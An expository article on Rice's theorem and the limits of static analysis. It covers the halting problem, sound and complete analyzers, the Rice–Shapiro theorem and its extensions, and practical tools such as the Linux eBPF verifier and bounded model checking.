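# Rice's theorem and the limits of static analysis, for programs and for neural networks

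## What Rice's theorem says, and the terms it needs

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. It covers questions about what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever outputs a 7 or whether it returns the square of any number it receives. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program. The American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published it in 1953.

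Rice's theorem implies that nobody can build a tool that correctly reports, for every program, whether it does what it should. Yet programmers use error-finding tools every day, and some prove that certain errors cannot occur. Explaining why these facts are compatible requires some precise terms.

### Programs that may never stop

A program receives an input and may produce an output. Both can be treated as whole numbers, since a whole number can encode any text or image. The program then computes a function from numbers to numbers. This function may be partial, meaning that it has no value at some inputs, which are the inputs on which the program never stops. A function that has a value at every input is total.

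A program can run forever because it loops, repeating the same steps on the same data, or because it searches for something that does not exist. *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) illustrates the second case with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. In a variant of that example, a program reads a number n and looks for a twin-prime pair above n. If there are infinitely many such pairs, the program stops on every input. If there are only finitely many, it searches forever when n is large enough, without repeating itself. Mathematicians do not know whether there are infinitely many, so nobody knows whether this program, perhaps ten lines long, computes a total function.

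Programs are texts, so one program can take another as input, as every compiler does. One can also list all programs in a fixed order and number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Logicians write φₑ for the partial function that program number e computes. Adding a useless line to a program makes a new program, with a new number, that computes the same function. Every function that has a program therefore has infinitely many.

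The halting problem is to determine whether a given program stops on a given input. No procedure can do this in every case. If one could, we could use it to write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and checks whether p would stop when given its own text. If p would stop, q loops forever; otherwise, q stops. When given its own text, q would then stop if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

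Textbooks usually credit this proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the proof nor the halting problem there, and the word "halt" does not appear. The paper is about machines that ideally run forever, printing the binary digits of a number one after another. Turing called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits, and he proved that no machine can determine whether any given machine is circle-free.

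Turing's argument supposes that a testing machine exists and uses it to build a machine H. H goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on and tests whether each one is the number of a circle-free machine. When it finds the k-th circle-free machine, it computes the k-th digit of that machine's output and prints it. Every stage of this work finishes, so H prints infinitely many digits and is itself circle-free. Eventually H reaches its own number. The test must classify H as circle-free, so H must then compute the same digit of its own output that it is trying to print. This computation never finishes, so H is not circle-free, which is a contradiction. The testing machine therefore cannot exist.

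From this, Turing showed that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print the symbol 0. That question is almost the halting problem, since we can treat printing a 0 as the signal to stop. The familiar self-referential proof appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that it is still reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

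### Deciding and half-deciding

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if a single procedure that always stops answers it correctly for every program. The halting problem is undecidable. Undecidability is a property of the whole infinite set of cases, not of any single case. For example, a simple tool can recognise that a program whose only instruction is "stop" will stop.

A question is semi-decidable if one procedure confirms every "yes" case in finite time but may run forever on a "no" case. The halting problem meets this weaker condition, because running a program until it stops confirms that it halts. A program that is still running after a week might stop in the next second, or it might never stop. Some "no" cases can also be detected, since a program that returns to exactly the same state as before will repeat itself forever. The difficult cases, as Hamkins and Nenu point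 out, are computations that go on forever and never repeat.

If a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because one can run the two procedures side by side until one of them confirms its answer. Since halting is semi-decidable but not decidable, "this program runs forever" is not even semi-decidable. Similarly, whether a program can crash on some input is semi-decidable. One can run it for one step on input 0, then for two steps on inputs 0 and 1, then for three steps on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on, and any crash that exists will eventually turn up. But "this program never crashes" is not semi-decidable. Turing's circle-free question is strictly harder than the halting problem, so even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem could not decide it.

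### The theorem

Rice's theorem applies to semantic properties. A property of programs is semantic, or extensional, if it depends only on input-output behaviour, so that two programs that compute the same function both have it or both lack it. "Returns the square of its input" is semantic, and so are "stops on input 0" and "gives the same results as the program in last year's release". Syntactic properties depend on how the program is written, such as whether it contains an if-then-else statement, is longer than a thousand lines, or uses a variable called *total*. The theorem does not apply to these properties, which anyone can check by reading the text.

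A semantic property is non-trivial if it is true of at least one computable function and false of at least one other. The property "computes some function" is trivial because it is true of all programs, so a procedure that always answers yes decides it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable.

The formal version uses the numbering of programs. Let C be a set of partial computable functions. The index set of C is the set of all numbers e for which φₑ belongs to C, that is, the numbers of all programs that compute a function in C. The theorem then reads:

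> The index set of C is decidable if and only if C is empty or C contains every partial computable function.

If C contains only the squaring function, for example, its index set contains the number of every program that squares its input, however roundabout the program. To decide this set, an algorithm would have to determine whether any given program computes the squaring function. A set of program numbers is an index set exactly when, for any two programs that compute the same function, it contains both of their numbers or neither. Index sets are therefore the same thing as semantic properties.

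Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, put the result a little differently. He associated each program with the set of all values it outputs, and showed that a procedure can decide whether a program's set belongs to a given class only if the class is trivial, meaning that it is empty or contains every such set. He concluded that no general method extracts any information at all about the set from the program, but added a sentence that popular accounts tend to leave out: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

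Rice also showed that some non-trivial semantic properties are semi-decidable, although none is decidable. For example, "outputs the number k at some point" is semi-decidable, while "never outputs anything" is not. He proved a corresponding undecidability result for programs that stop on every input, and noted that it holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Such programs always stop, but a question about all their outputs still covers infinitely many inputs.

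The theorem is dated to both 1951 and 1953 in the literature. Rice submitted the paper to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in November 1951, but it moved to the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, which published it in March 1953. Most of the paper's results come from his Syracuse thesis under Paul Rosenbloom. Rice acknowledged that J. C. E. Dekker had introduced the underlying concepts, in a somewhat different form, in another Syracuse thesis a year earlier.

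### Sound and complete analyzers

Static analysis means working out facts about a program's behaviour from its text, without running it on particular inputs. A tool that does this, called an analyzer, typically looks for one kind of error, such as division by zero, and raises an alarm wherever it concludes the error might occur. Both an alarm and the absence of one can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer set these out in an article for Communications of the ACM, and the table follows his scheme with slightly different labels.

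| | The error can occur | The error cannot occur |
|---|---|---|
| **The analyzer raises an alarm** | caught error | false alarm |
| **The analyzer raises no alarm** | missed error | correct pass |

An analyzer is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. Suppose a program contains a hundred divisions, four of which can divide by zero. A sound analyzer might flag those four and six others. A complete analyzer might flag only three of the four and nothing else.

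Neither soundness nor completeness alone makes a tool useful. A tool that raises an alarm at every line is sound, and a tool that never raises one is complete. Meyer makes this point about his bank, which could stop all fraud by rejecting every transaction. To judge a sound analyzer, one therefore also needs to know how many false alarms it raises.

What counts as an error also has to be decided beforehand. An analyzer might wrongly classify a piece of code as dead, meaning that no run of the program ever reaches it. In a style checker that warns programmers about dead code, this mistake is a false alarm, and the tool is incomplete. In a compiler that deletes dead code, the same mistake removes code that the program needs, and Meyer classes it as unsoundness.

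More confusingly, part of the literature swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". Two examples are papers on detecting data races, which are errors where parts of a program that run at the same time use the same memory without coordination. Roemer and Bond (2019), in *Online Set-Based Dynamic Analysis for Sound Predictive Race Detection*, call an analysis sound if it reports no false races. Pavlogiannis (2019), in *Fast, Sound and Effectively Complete Dynamic Race Detection*, likewise uses "sound" to mean that there are no false alarms and "complete" to mean that all races are detected.

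Both meanings of "sound" come from logic, where a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments (Xie, Naik and colleagues, *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*). A tool built to prove programs safe reports "no error here", so it is sound if it misses no errors, while a tool built to find bugs reports "here is an error", so it is sound if it raises no false alarms. Smaragdakis (2016), in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, describes this as a split between static analysis, where "sound" means catching all bugs, and dynamic analysis, which observes a program while it runs and where "sound" means warning only of real bugs.

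That rule of thumb is not reliable either. The secure-coding wiki of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University covers static tools, yet it calls a tool sound if it raises no false alarms. The *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, which the US standards institute NIST wrote for a comparison of tools, uses the word in a third way. A finding can be either "buggy" or "not buggy", and a tool is sound if all its findings are correct, even if it reports nothing about places in the code that it cannot settle. The only reliable check is to find out which cell of the table the tool's makers guarantee to be empty.

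### The practical form

Some errors show in the input-output behaviour of some programs but not others. If a programming language can express every computable function, no analyzer that checks its programs for such an error can be sound, complete, automatic and guaranteed to stop, all at once. Such an analyzer would return the right answer for every program, without help and in finite time, and so would decide a non-trivial semantic property, which Rice's theorem rules out.

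Teachers often shorten the list. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon combine soundness and completeness into "exact reasoning", so that an analyzer can have any two of exact, automatic and terminating. *Program Analysis* (Oh, 2026) lists soundness, completeness and automation. The four-part version is more useful for judging a tool because it separates the ways the tool can fall short. It may miss errors, raise false alarms, need hints from a person, or run with no guarantee of finishing. Every analyzer that accepts all programs in such a language has at least one of these defects.

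## Checking whether the theorem covers a given question

Rice's theorem covers a question about programs only if certain conditions hold. Its proof is short, and working through one example makes clear why each condition is needed.

### The proof on one example

Suppose a company keeps a secret number, 4711, and wants a tool that determines, for any program, whether some input makes it output 4711. This property is semantic because it depends only on what the program outputs for each input. It is also non-trivial, since a program that outputs 4711 on every input has it and a program that loops forever on every input does not.

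Assume that some procedure D always stops and answers this question correctly for every program. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program P:

```
P(y):
    run M on w and discard the result
    output 4711
```

P ignores its own input y. We can write P by copying the text of M into a template, without running the result. If M stops on w, P reaches its last line and outputs 4711. If M runs forever on w, P outputs nothing. P can therefore output the secret if and only if M stops on w, so running D on the text of P would tell us whether M stops on w. This would work for every M and w, so D would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. D therefore cannot exist.

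The argument works for every property that the empty function lacks, not only those about secrets. The last line of P can take any program with the property and run it on input y. P then computes either the same function as that program or the empty function, which has no value at any input.

Other properties, such as "never outputs the secret", are true of the empty function, since a program that runs forever outputs nothing. For these, the last line of P must run a program that lacks the property, such as the leaking program in this example. P then has the property if and only if M runs forever on w, so reversing D's answer again solves the halting problem. The two cases cover every non-trivial property, because if the empty function has the property, some program lacks it, and vice versa. That program can go in the last line. Röger (2024) proves the general theorem using these two cases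 in *Rice's Theorem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Basel.

Whether the empty function has a property matters for tools that only try to confirm the property. If it does, a procedure that confirmed the property whenever it held could also confirm that M runs forever whenever that was true, and no procedure can do that for every M. A program that runs forever without doing anything meets every requirement not to do something, so no procedure can confirm such a requirement for every program that meets it. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* states the theorem in a sharper form, in which every non-trivial property is at least as hard as the halting problem or at least as hard as its complement.

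### The conditions

| Condition | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|
| The property is semantic | The theorem does not apply, and the question may be decidable or undecidable |
| The property is non-trivial | The answer is the same for every program |
| The question covers all programs of a general language | The answer depends on which programs remain |
| Memory is unbounded | Exhaustive search decides the question in principle, often at an impossible cost |
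| Every answer must be exact | Useful tools exist, but they raise false alarms, miss errors or sometimes answer "unknown" |
| The procedure must always stop | Some properties can be confirmed, though not decided |

A property is not semantic if two programs can compute the same function but differ in the property. "Stops within five steps on input 0" is not semantic, because a slower program can compute the same function. Arbital's *Rice's Theorem* points out that anyone can decide this question by running the program for five steps. The same method decides any question about one input with a fixed time limit, although it can take a lot of computation if the limit is large.

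A trivial property can look nontrivial. One of Röger's examples is the set of functions that a machine with an even number of states can compute. Every computable function belongs to this set, because one can add a useless state to any machine with an odd number of states, so the answer is always yes. For the property "computes the function that solves the halting problem", the answer is always no, because no program computes that function.

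A language is general, or Turing-complete, if it can express every computable function, as Python and Java can. Restricting the language can make a question decidable, but it can be hard to tell which restrictions are enough. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, discuss programs that only assign linear expressions such as 2x + 1 to variables and choose their branches arbitrarily, without testing any condition. For these programs, Michael Karr's algorithm finds every linear equation between variables, such as 2x − 3y = 1, that always holds at a given point in the program. Finding these equations becomes undecidable if the programs may also test whether two variables are equal.

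Baldan and colleagues showed that very simple programs of this kind are Turing-complete. They need only set a variable to 0, copy a variable, add 1, and continue if two values are equal. The language has no test for continuing only if x and y differ, but a program can get the same effect by setting a spare variable z to either x + 1 or y + 1, adding 1 to it any number of times, and continuing if z equals x or y. If x and y are equal, z starts above both and never equals either. If they differ, z can start just above the smaller and increase until it equals the larger.

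Java does not allow a program to read a variable that has no value yet. Whether a program would ever do so is undecidable, so the compiler gives up exactness and rejects any program in which it cannot establish that a variable has a value when the program reads it. Grinnell College's *Rice's Theorem*, a course reading, gives the example of a program that sets x to 5 only if a function called *alwaysTrue* returns true, and then prints x. The function always returns true, so the program is harmless, but the compiler rejects it because it does not work out what *alwaysTrue* returns.

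### Real computers have finite memory

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover real computers, because it concerns machines with unlimited memory and every real computer's memory is finite. A device with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no further input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, and if it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. Running it for 2ⁿ steps therefore settles whether it stops.

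But 2ⁿ grows very quickly. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 41 billion digits.

These figures are for the crudest method. Much faster methods work for many programs, but no known method is fast for all of them. Deciding whether a device with limited memory will stop is PSPACE-complete, so a fast general method would also quickly solve every other problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it does not.

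An exact tool also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges, or more. Suppose a tool runs in n bits of memory and correctly predicts whether any program that needs slightly more than n bits will stop. One could then write a program that runs the tool on a given text and does the opposite of what the tool predicts. This program needs only slightly more than n bits, so the tool would have to be right about it, but the prediction is wrong when the program is given its own text.

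Unbounded memory is the right assumption for many questions. Source code usually sets no limit on memory, and a programmer who asks whether a sorting routine works wants an answer for lists of any length, on future computers as well as present ones.

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates whose computation always finishes. One can try every input to a circuit, so the relevant question is how much computation an answer takes. The same is true of neural networks, whose forward pass has a fixed number of operations. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* belongs to a line of research, begun by Borchert and Stephan, on counterparts of Rice's theorem for Boolean circuits.

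### Three misreadings

The theorem is about deciding a property for all programs, so it doesn't cover a question about a single program. For example, nobody knows whether the twin-prime program described earlier stops on every input, yet that question is decidable in the technical sense, because either a procedure that always answers yes or one that always answers no is correct.

The same holds for any finite collection of programs. For forty programs there are 2⁴⁰ possible lists of yes-or-no answers. One of these lists is correct, and a procedure that looks up its answers in that list is a decider. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out determining whether a particular program is safe, or whether a particular AI system is aligned with human intentions.

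Proofs, however, have a related limit. Suppose a formal proof system proved only true statements and could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does. One could then decide the halting problem by running any program while searching through all the proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof that it runs forever turned up. No algorithm can decide the halting problem, so any formal system that proves only true statements must lack such a proof for some program that runs forever. A stronger system may contain the missing proof, but it will lack such proofs for other programs.

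An undecidable problem can still be easy in most cases. As Arbital notes, a procedure may settle whether the programs in some large class are free of bugs. Suppose a procedure always stops, answers yes, no or unknown, and is right whenever it answers yes or no. It must answer "unknown" for infinitely many programs, because otherwise adding a finite table of the missing answers would make it a decider. But infinitely many programs can still be a small share of the total, and the theorem gives no information about the size of that share. For example, infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a million, but they make up only one in a million of all whole numbers.

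Most properties of programs are undecidable, by a counting argument. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, point out that every set of programs corresponds to a property, so there are uncountably many properties. There are only countably many procedures to decide them. This argument does not identify any particular undecidable property, whereas Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

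A question outside the theorem can still be undecidable, and assuming otherwise is the last misreading. Grinnell College's example is whether a machine ever writes a 0 on its tape. This question is not semantic, because a machine could use a different symbol for its rough work and still compute the same function. Turing showed that it is undecidable, and the halting problem gives a short proof. Given any machine M and input w, we can replace the symbol 0 with a new symbol throughout and make the machine write a real 0 when M would have stopped. The new machine writes a 0 if and only if M stops on w.

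Many questions that programmers ask are of this kind. Röger describes several as undecidable by Rice's theorem together with a small reduction, meaning a construction like the program P. These include whether a variable can ever be null, whether a buffer can overflow and whether a piece of code is dead. For dead code, we put the line in question after an instruction to run M on w. The line is then dead if and only if M runs forever on w.

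### What running a program can confirm

A procedure can confirm some semantic properties, such as "outputs the secret on some input", by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer, but it may run forever if the program lacks the property. The Rice–Shapiro theorem identifies the properties that such a procedure can confirm.

The theorem uses the idea of a finite part of a function. This is a table of finitely many inputs and their outputs, treated as a function that has no value anywhere else. If some procedure confirms a semantic property for every program that has it, then a function has the property exactly when some finite part of the function has it. In other words, a finite number of observed outputs must be enough to establish the property, whatever the program does on all other inputs. (For the converse, a procedure must also be able to list the tables that are sufficient.)

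The proof again uses a program M and an input w. Suppose a computable function f has the property but none of its finite parts does. We can write a program that, on input y, runs M on w for y steps. If M has stopped by then, the program loops forever, and otherwise it computes f(y). If M never stops, this program computes f, which has the property. If M stops after t steps, the program produces outputs only for inputs below t, so it computes a finite part of f, which lacks the property. A procedure that confirmed the property would therefore also confirm that M never stops on w, and no procedure can do that in general.

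Suppose instead that a finite part g has the property but the whole function f does not. We can write a program that runs two tasks in parallel on input y. One computes g(y), and the other runs M on w and then computes f(y). The program outputs whichever result comes first, and the two results agree wherever both exist. If M runs forever, the program computes g and has the property. If M stops, the program computes f and lacks the property. A procedure that confirmed the property would again confirm that M runs forever.

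In the following table, refuting a property means confirming its opposite.

| Property | Can a procedure confirm it? | Can a procedure refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the secret on some input | Yes | No |
| Never outputs the secret | No | Yes |
| Squares each input from 0 to 99 correctly | Yes | No |
| Squares every input correctly | No | No |
| Stops on only finitely many inputs | No | No |

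A hundred test runs settle the question in the third row if the program passes or gives a wrong answer. But a program that runs forever on input 5 also fails, and no general procedure can establish that such a program will never produce the right answer.

If the programs are known to stop on every input, a procedure that tests inputs one by one will eventually find a wrong output from any program that doesn't square every input correctly. Even then, no procedure can decide for all such programs whether they square every input correctly.

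### Properties of the code and the run

Intensional properties, such as running time, depend on how a program computes its result and not only on the result. Baldan and colleagues note that Rice's theorem leaves out intensional properties that are very important in programming practice, and several researchers have extended the theorem to cover them.

Moyen and Simonsen explain these extensions by sorting programs into groups, where two programs are in the same group if they compute the same function. Rice's theorem concerns the properties that, within each group, either all programs have or none do. With smaller groups, more properties meet this condition, and one can ask whether the theorem still holds for them.

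In 2008 Andrea Asperti did this for running time. He put two programs in the same group only if they compute the same function and, as the input gets longer, their running times grow at the same rate. A program that sorts n items in time proportional to n² is therefore in a different group from one that takes time proportional to n log n. Asperti proved a version of Rice's theorem for these groups.

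A different proof of Rice's theorem helps to explain why such extensions are possible. Arbital sketches it using a fixed-point theorem, according to which every automatic way of altering programs leaves the function of at least one program unchanged. A closely related result allows programmers to write programs that use their own text. Suppose that D decides some property, that program a has it and that program b lacks it. Write a program q:

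```
q(y):
    run D on the text of q
    if the answer is yes, do what b does on y
    if the answer is no, do what a does on y
```

If D answers yes, q computes the same function as b, which lacks the property. If D answers no, q computes the same function as a, which has it. Either way, D is wrong about q. Running D on the text of q takes the same number of steps for every input y, so it does not affect how fast q's running time grows. The argument therefore works, in essence, for Asperti's groups as well.

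The proof also works for some properties that are not semantic. It is enough that every program that computes the same function as a has the property, and every program that computes the same function as b lacks it. The property can divide all other programs in any way. In 2019 Moyen and Simonsen proved a general theorem based on this weaker condition.

One example is "stops when given its own text", the version of the halting problem in the familiar self-referential proof. Rice's theorem does not cover this property because it is not semantic. Two programs with different texts can compute the same function, yet one might stop on its own text while the other does not. But every program that stops on all inputs has the property, and every program that never stops lacks it, so the weaker condition holds. Baldan and colleagues use their generalisation to prove from this that the property is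 undecidable.

Their theorem covers many ways of grouping programs, subject to two main conditions. First, it must be possible to add preliminary work to a program automatically without moving the program to another group. Second, there must be an interpreter, meaning a program that runs any other program from its text, that preserves the feature on which the groups depend. Whether such an interpreter exists can depend on the type of machine. For running time, single-tape Turing machines have one, while machines with several tapes apparently do not.

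When the conditions hold, any property that contains one whole group and excludes another is undecidable. No procedure can decide whether a program's running time grows no faster than n log n, whether it grows at least that fast, or whether the program sorts its input in time proportional to n log n. It also follows that no automatic transformation changes the growth rate of every program's running time, even if it may change what the programs compute.

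Not every feature meets the theorem's conditions. Baldan and colleagues give the example of the number of different variables a program uses during a run. Their theorem requires a feature that can be undefined, but this number is defined even for a run that never ends. The theorem therefore does not settle whether questions about this number are decidable.

The extended theorem also implies that a sound analyzer, one that raises an alarm for every program that can output the secret, must raise some false alarms if it always stops. For any harmless computable function f, such as the function that always returns 0, we can write a program that first runs the analyzer on its own text. The program outputs the secret if there is no alarm and computes f if there is one. The analyzer must raise an alarm, because otherwise the program would output the secret. The program therefore computes f, and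 the alarm is false.

Every sound analyzer of this kind therefore raises a false alarm on at least one program for each harmless function, which makes infinitely many false alarms. Baldan and colleagues conclude that an alarm from such an analyzer gives no certain information about the program, which could be computing any function. Other programs for the same harmless function may still pass, and a programmer can often remove a false alarm by rewriting the code to do the same thing in a form that the analyzer accepts. In the Java example, assigning 5 to x directly is enough.

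## Choosing which guarantee to give up

Programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless code because a sound analyzer rejects it. Someone who needs to know what a program does can also choose a tool that gives up a different guarantee.

| What to accept | What it costs | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Someone must examine each alarm or rewrite the code | A single missed error could do great harm |
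| Missed errors | The absence of an alarm proves nothing | Errors are cheap to correct later, and developers would ignore a tool that is often wrong |
| "Unknown", or a search that may never end | Some questions stay open | Another method or a person can deal with the open cases |
| A restricted set of programs | Programmers must rewrite safe programs that do not fit | Whoever runs the programs can refuse them |
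| A limit on the runs examined | Errors beyond the limit go unnoticed | Runs are short, or errors usually appear early |
| Proofs written by people | Years of specialist work | The program is small and a great deal depends on it |

The choice between false alarms and missed errors depends on how much harm each would do. Makers of flight-control software are willing to examine hundreds of false alarms, because one missed error might bring down an aircraft. They would choose a sound analyzer, which typically computes with sets of values large enough to include everything that can occur. Website developers can correct most errors within hours, and they soon stop reading the output of a tool that is usually wrong, so they would accept some missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms.

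A tool that may answer "unknown" does not mislead its users, but it is useful only if someone can deal with the cases it leaves undecided. A search that may run forever is much the same in practice, because users set a time limit and treat an unfinished search as "unknown".

### Restricting the programs

Most programmers know language restriction in the form of a type system. The compiler gives every expression a type, such as whole number or text, and rejects any program that uses an expression in a way its type does not allow. A typical compiler for such a language rejects this line:

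```
(if x == x then 5 else "five") + 1
```

A program that adds 1 to 5 if a whole number x equals itself, and adds 1 to a string otherwise, would only ever add 1 to 5. The compiler still rejects it because one of the branches is a string. In return, no program that passes the type check ever adds a number to a string, whatever its input. Having a valid type is a property of a program's source code, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

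The Linux kernel imposes a much stricter restriction. The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and can reach all memory, so an error there can crash the machine. eBPF lets users add small programs to the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The kernel runs such a program only if the eBPF verifier, a static analyzer inside the kernel, can first establish that it is safe. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists what "safe" means here. The program must stop, use only memory it is allowed to use, treat data as the right type, release any locks it takes, stay within the kernel's small stack and avoid operations with undefined results.

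The verifier steps through the program one instruction at a time, without real inputs. For each register, a slot for one value the program is using, it keeps a description of the possible contents. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, this description includes a type: empty, plain number, or pointer (the address of a particular kind of memory). The verifier rejects a program that reads an empty register or uses a plain number as an address.

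For numbers, the verifier also records the smallest and largest possible values. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that the verifier keeps four such ranges, one that allows negative numbers and one that doesn't for both the whole 64-bit register and its lower half. It also records which individual bits are known. For example, the pattern 01x0, where x is an unknown bit, means the value is 4 or 6.

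At a branch, the verifier follows both sides and adjusts the ranges. If a register holds a number from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier continues with 21 to 30 on one side and 10 to 20 on the other. It prunes, or skips, a path if it has already accepted the same point in the program with a description that covers the new one.

Following so many paths can take a long time, so the verifier rejects a program if it has not finished after inspecting one million instructions. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives the limits before version 5.2 of the kernel as 4,000 instructions in the program and 128,000 inspected. An instruction counts each time the verifier reaches it, so a short program with many branches can exceed the current limit. Programmers often get around it by splitting a program into several that hand over to one another, since the verifier examines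 each one separately.

Before Linux 5.3, the eBPF verifier rejected every program that contained a loop, and the kernel documentation still describes a first step that disallows loops. The verifier now accepts a loop if it can follow every iteration to the end. A loop with 100 iterations of 20 instructions uses 2,000 of the one million instructions the verifier may process, and more if the loop contains branches.

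### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

These rules keep out programs that run forever, but they do not make the verifier exact. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it always ends by byte 800. The verifier, however, keeps a separate range for each register, so it cannot track that the second record's start and length never add up to more than 800. It tracks only that each is between 0 and 800, concludes that the record might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

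Jia and colleagues found 72 changes to three eBPF projects in which developers had rewritten a safe program to get it past the verifier. In 27 of them, developers split or simplified a program to stay within the verifier's limits. One system, which speeds up a data cache, was designed as two programs and ended up as seven. In another 22 changes, developers steered the compiler towards machine instructions that the verifier could analyze. The verifier checks only the compiled program, so the same source code can pass or fail depending on how the compiler translates it.

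Jia and colleagues looked only for safe programs that were rejected, so their count does not show how common these are. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections from an initial set of 936 reports on programming sites and in the kernel's own tests. The program contained an error in 191 of them (81%). In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the compiler (18), the user's setup (14) or the verifier (12) caused the rejection. People are more likely to report a rejection that puzzles them, and some of the kernel's tests contain errors on purpose, so the shares in everyday use may differ.

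A false alarm can cause an outage. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe one in which the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost its connections. They trace such problems to the verifier following branches that can never run. Suppose the verifier's bit pattern shows that a register is exactly 15, but its range is still 0 to 15, and the program tests whether the register is at most 10. Older versions checked only the range and followed the impossible branch. They then computed a range from 15 to 10, discarded what they knew about the register, and sometimes rejected the program because of code that could never run. The fix is to treat such a contradiction as proof that the branch is impossible. The kernel now includes the central operation of their method for detecting these contradictions.

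Jia and colleagues propose replacing the verifier with a type system. In their system, Rex, programmers write kernel programs in the safe part of Rust, whose compiler checks how a program uses memory. Rex uses a timer to interrupt any program that runs too long, rather than trying to prove in advance that the program stops. This design avoids rejections caused by the verifier's limits, but the kernel then has to rely on the Rust compiler and on extra code that runs alongside each program.

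### Errors in the verifier

The verifier's makers intend it to be sound, but its code can contain errors. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes how the verifier could record too narrow a range for a register. When it loaded a new value, it combined the new range with an outdated one from an earlier instruction, so it could treat the register as holding one exact value while the running program held another. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009* describes a pruning error that could make the verifier skip a path that differed from those it had accepted, and so let an unsafe program through. Red Hat rated a similar flaw, *CVE-2026-53081*, as moderate because its version of Linux allows only administrators to load eBPF programs.

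Most known security flaws in eBPF are outside the verifier. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collects flaws from kernel fixes, automated bug reports and public catalogues. The largest group is in the code that supports eBPF programs while they run.

A correct verifier would still accept programs that do the wrong thing, since it checks only for safety. *Heimdall* (2026), which describes a system that translates eBPF programs into Rust, lists nine classes of bug that the verifier lets through. In 115 programs, the system found 137 places where the code called a kernel function without checking whether the call succeeded.

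### Examining only short runs

Bounded model checking limits which runs it checks instead of which programs it accepts. The user chooses a number k, and the tool translates the first k steps of the program into a logical formula that can be satisfied exactly when some input causes an error within k steps. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the formula. If it finds them, they give an input that triggers the error, so the alarm is real. If it proves that there are none, no input causes an error within k steps.

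A program copies its input, byte by byte, into a 256-byte buffer and never checks whether the buffer is full. In the 257th round of the loop, it writes outside the buffer. A tool that follows the loop for 100 rounds finds no error. This result covers all 256¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 bytes, far more than anyone could test one by one, but it gives no information about later rounds.

A bounded result is a full proof if no run can last longer than k steps. A tool can check this by asking the solver whether any input keeps a loop going past the limit. Some tools also try induction, checking whether k error-free steps in a row, starting from any state, always lead to another error-free step. If so, the result for the first k steps extends to all later ones. If both checks fail, the user can raise k, but the formula grows with it and may become too hard for the solver.

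Whether a program stops within k steps on every input is decidable, because a program can read only a limited amount of input in k steps. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) gives this as an example of what bounded model checking handles.

A bounded model checker examines a program only up to a set limit. If it has found no error by then, it reports that it found none, which is easy to mistake for a proof. The eBPF verifier also has a limit, but it rejects any program it has not finished examining.

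### A simpler question that is still undecidable

An analyzer can also simplify the problem by ignoring the program's conditions. It assumes that every path through the code can run, so an if statement may go either way and a loop may repeat any number of times. According to *On the Complexity of Flow-Sensitive Dataflow Analyses*, this assumption usually suffices to avoid undecidability. For example, the analyzer can then work out exactly which assignments to a variable may still be in force at each line. There are only finitely many assignments and lines, so it can keep adding possibilities until none remain.

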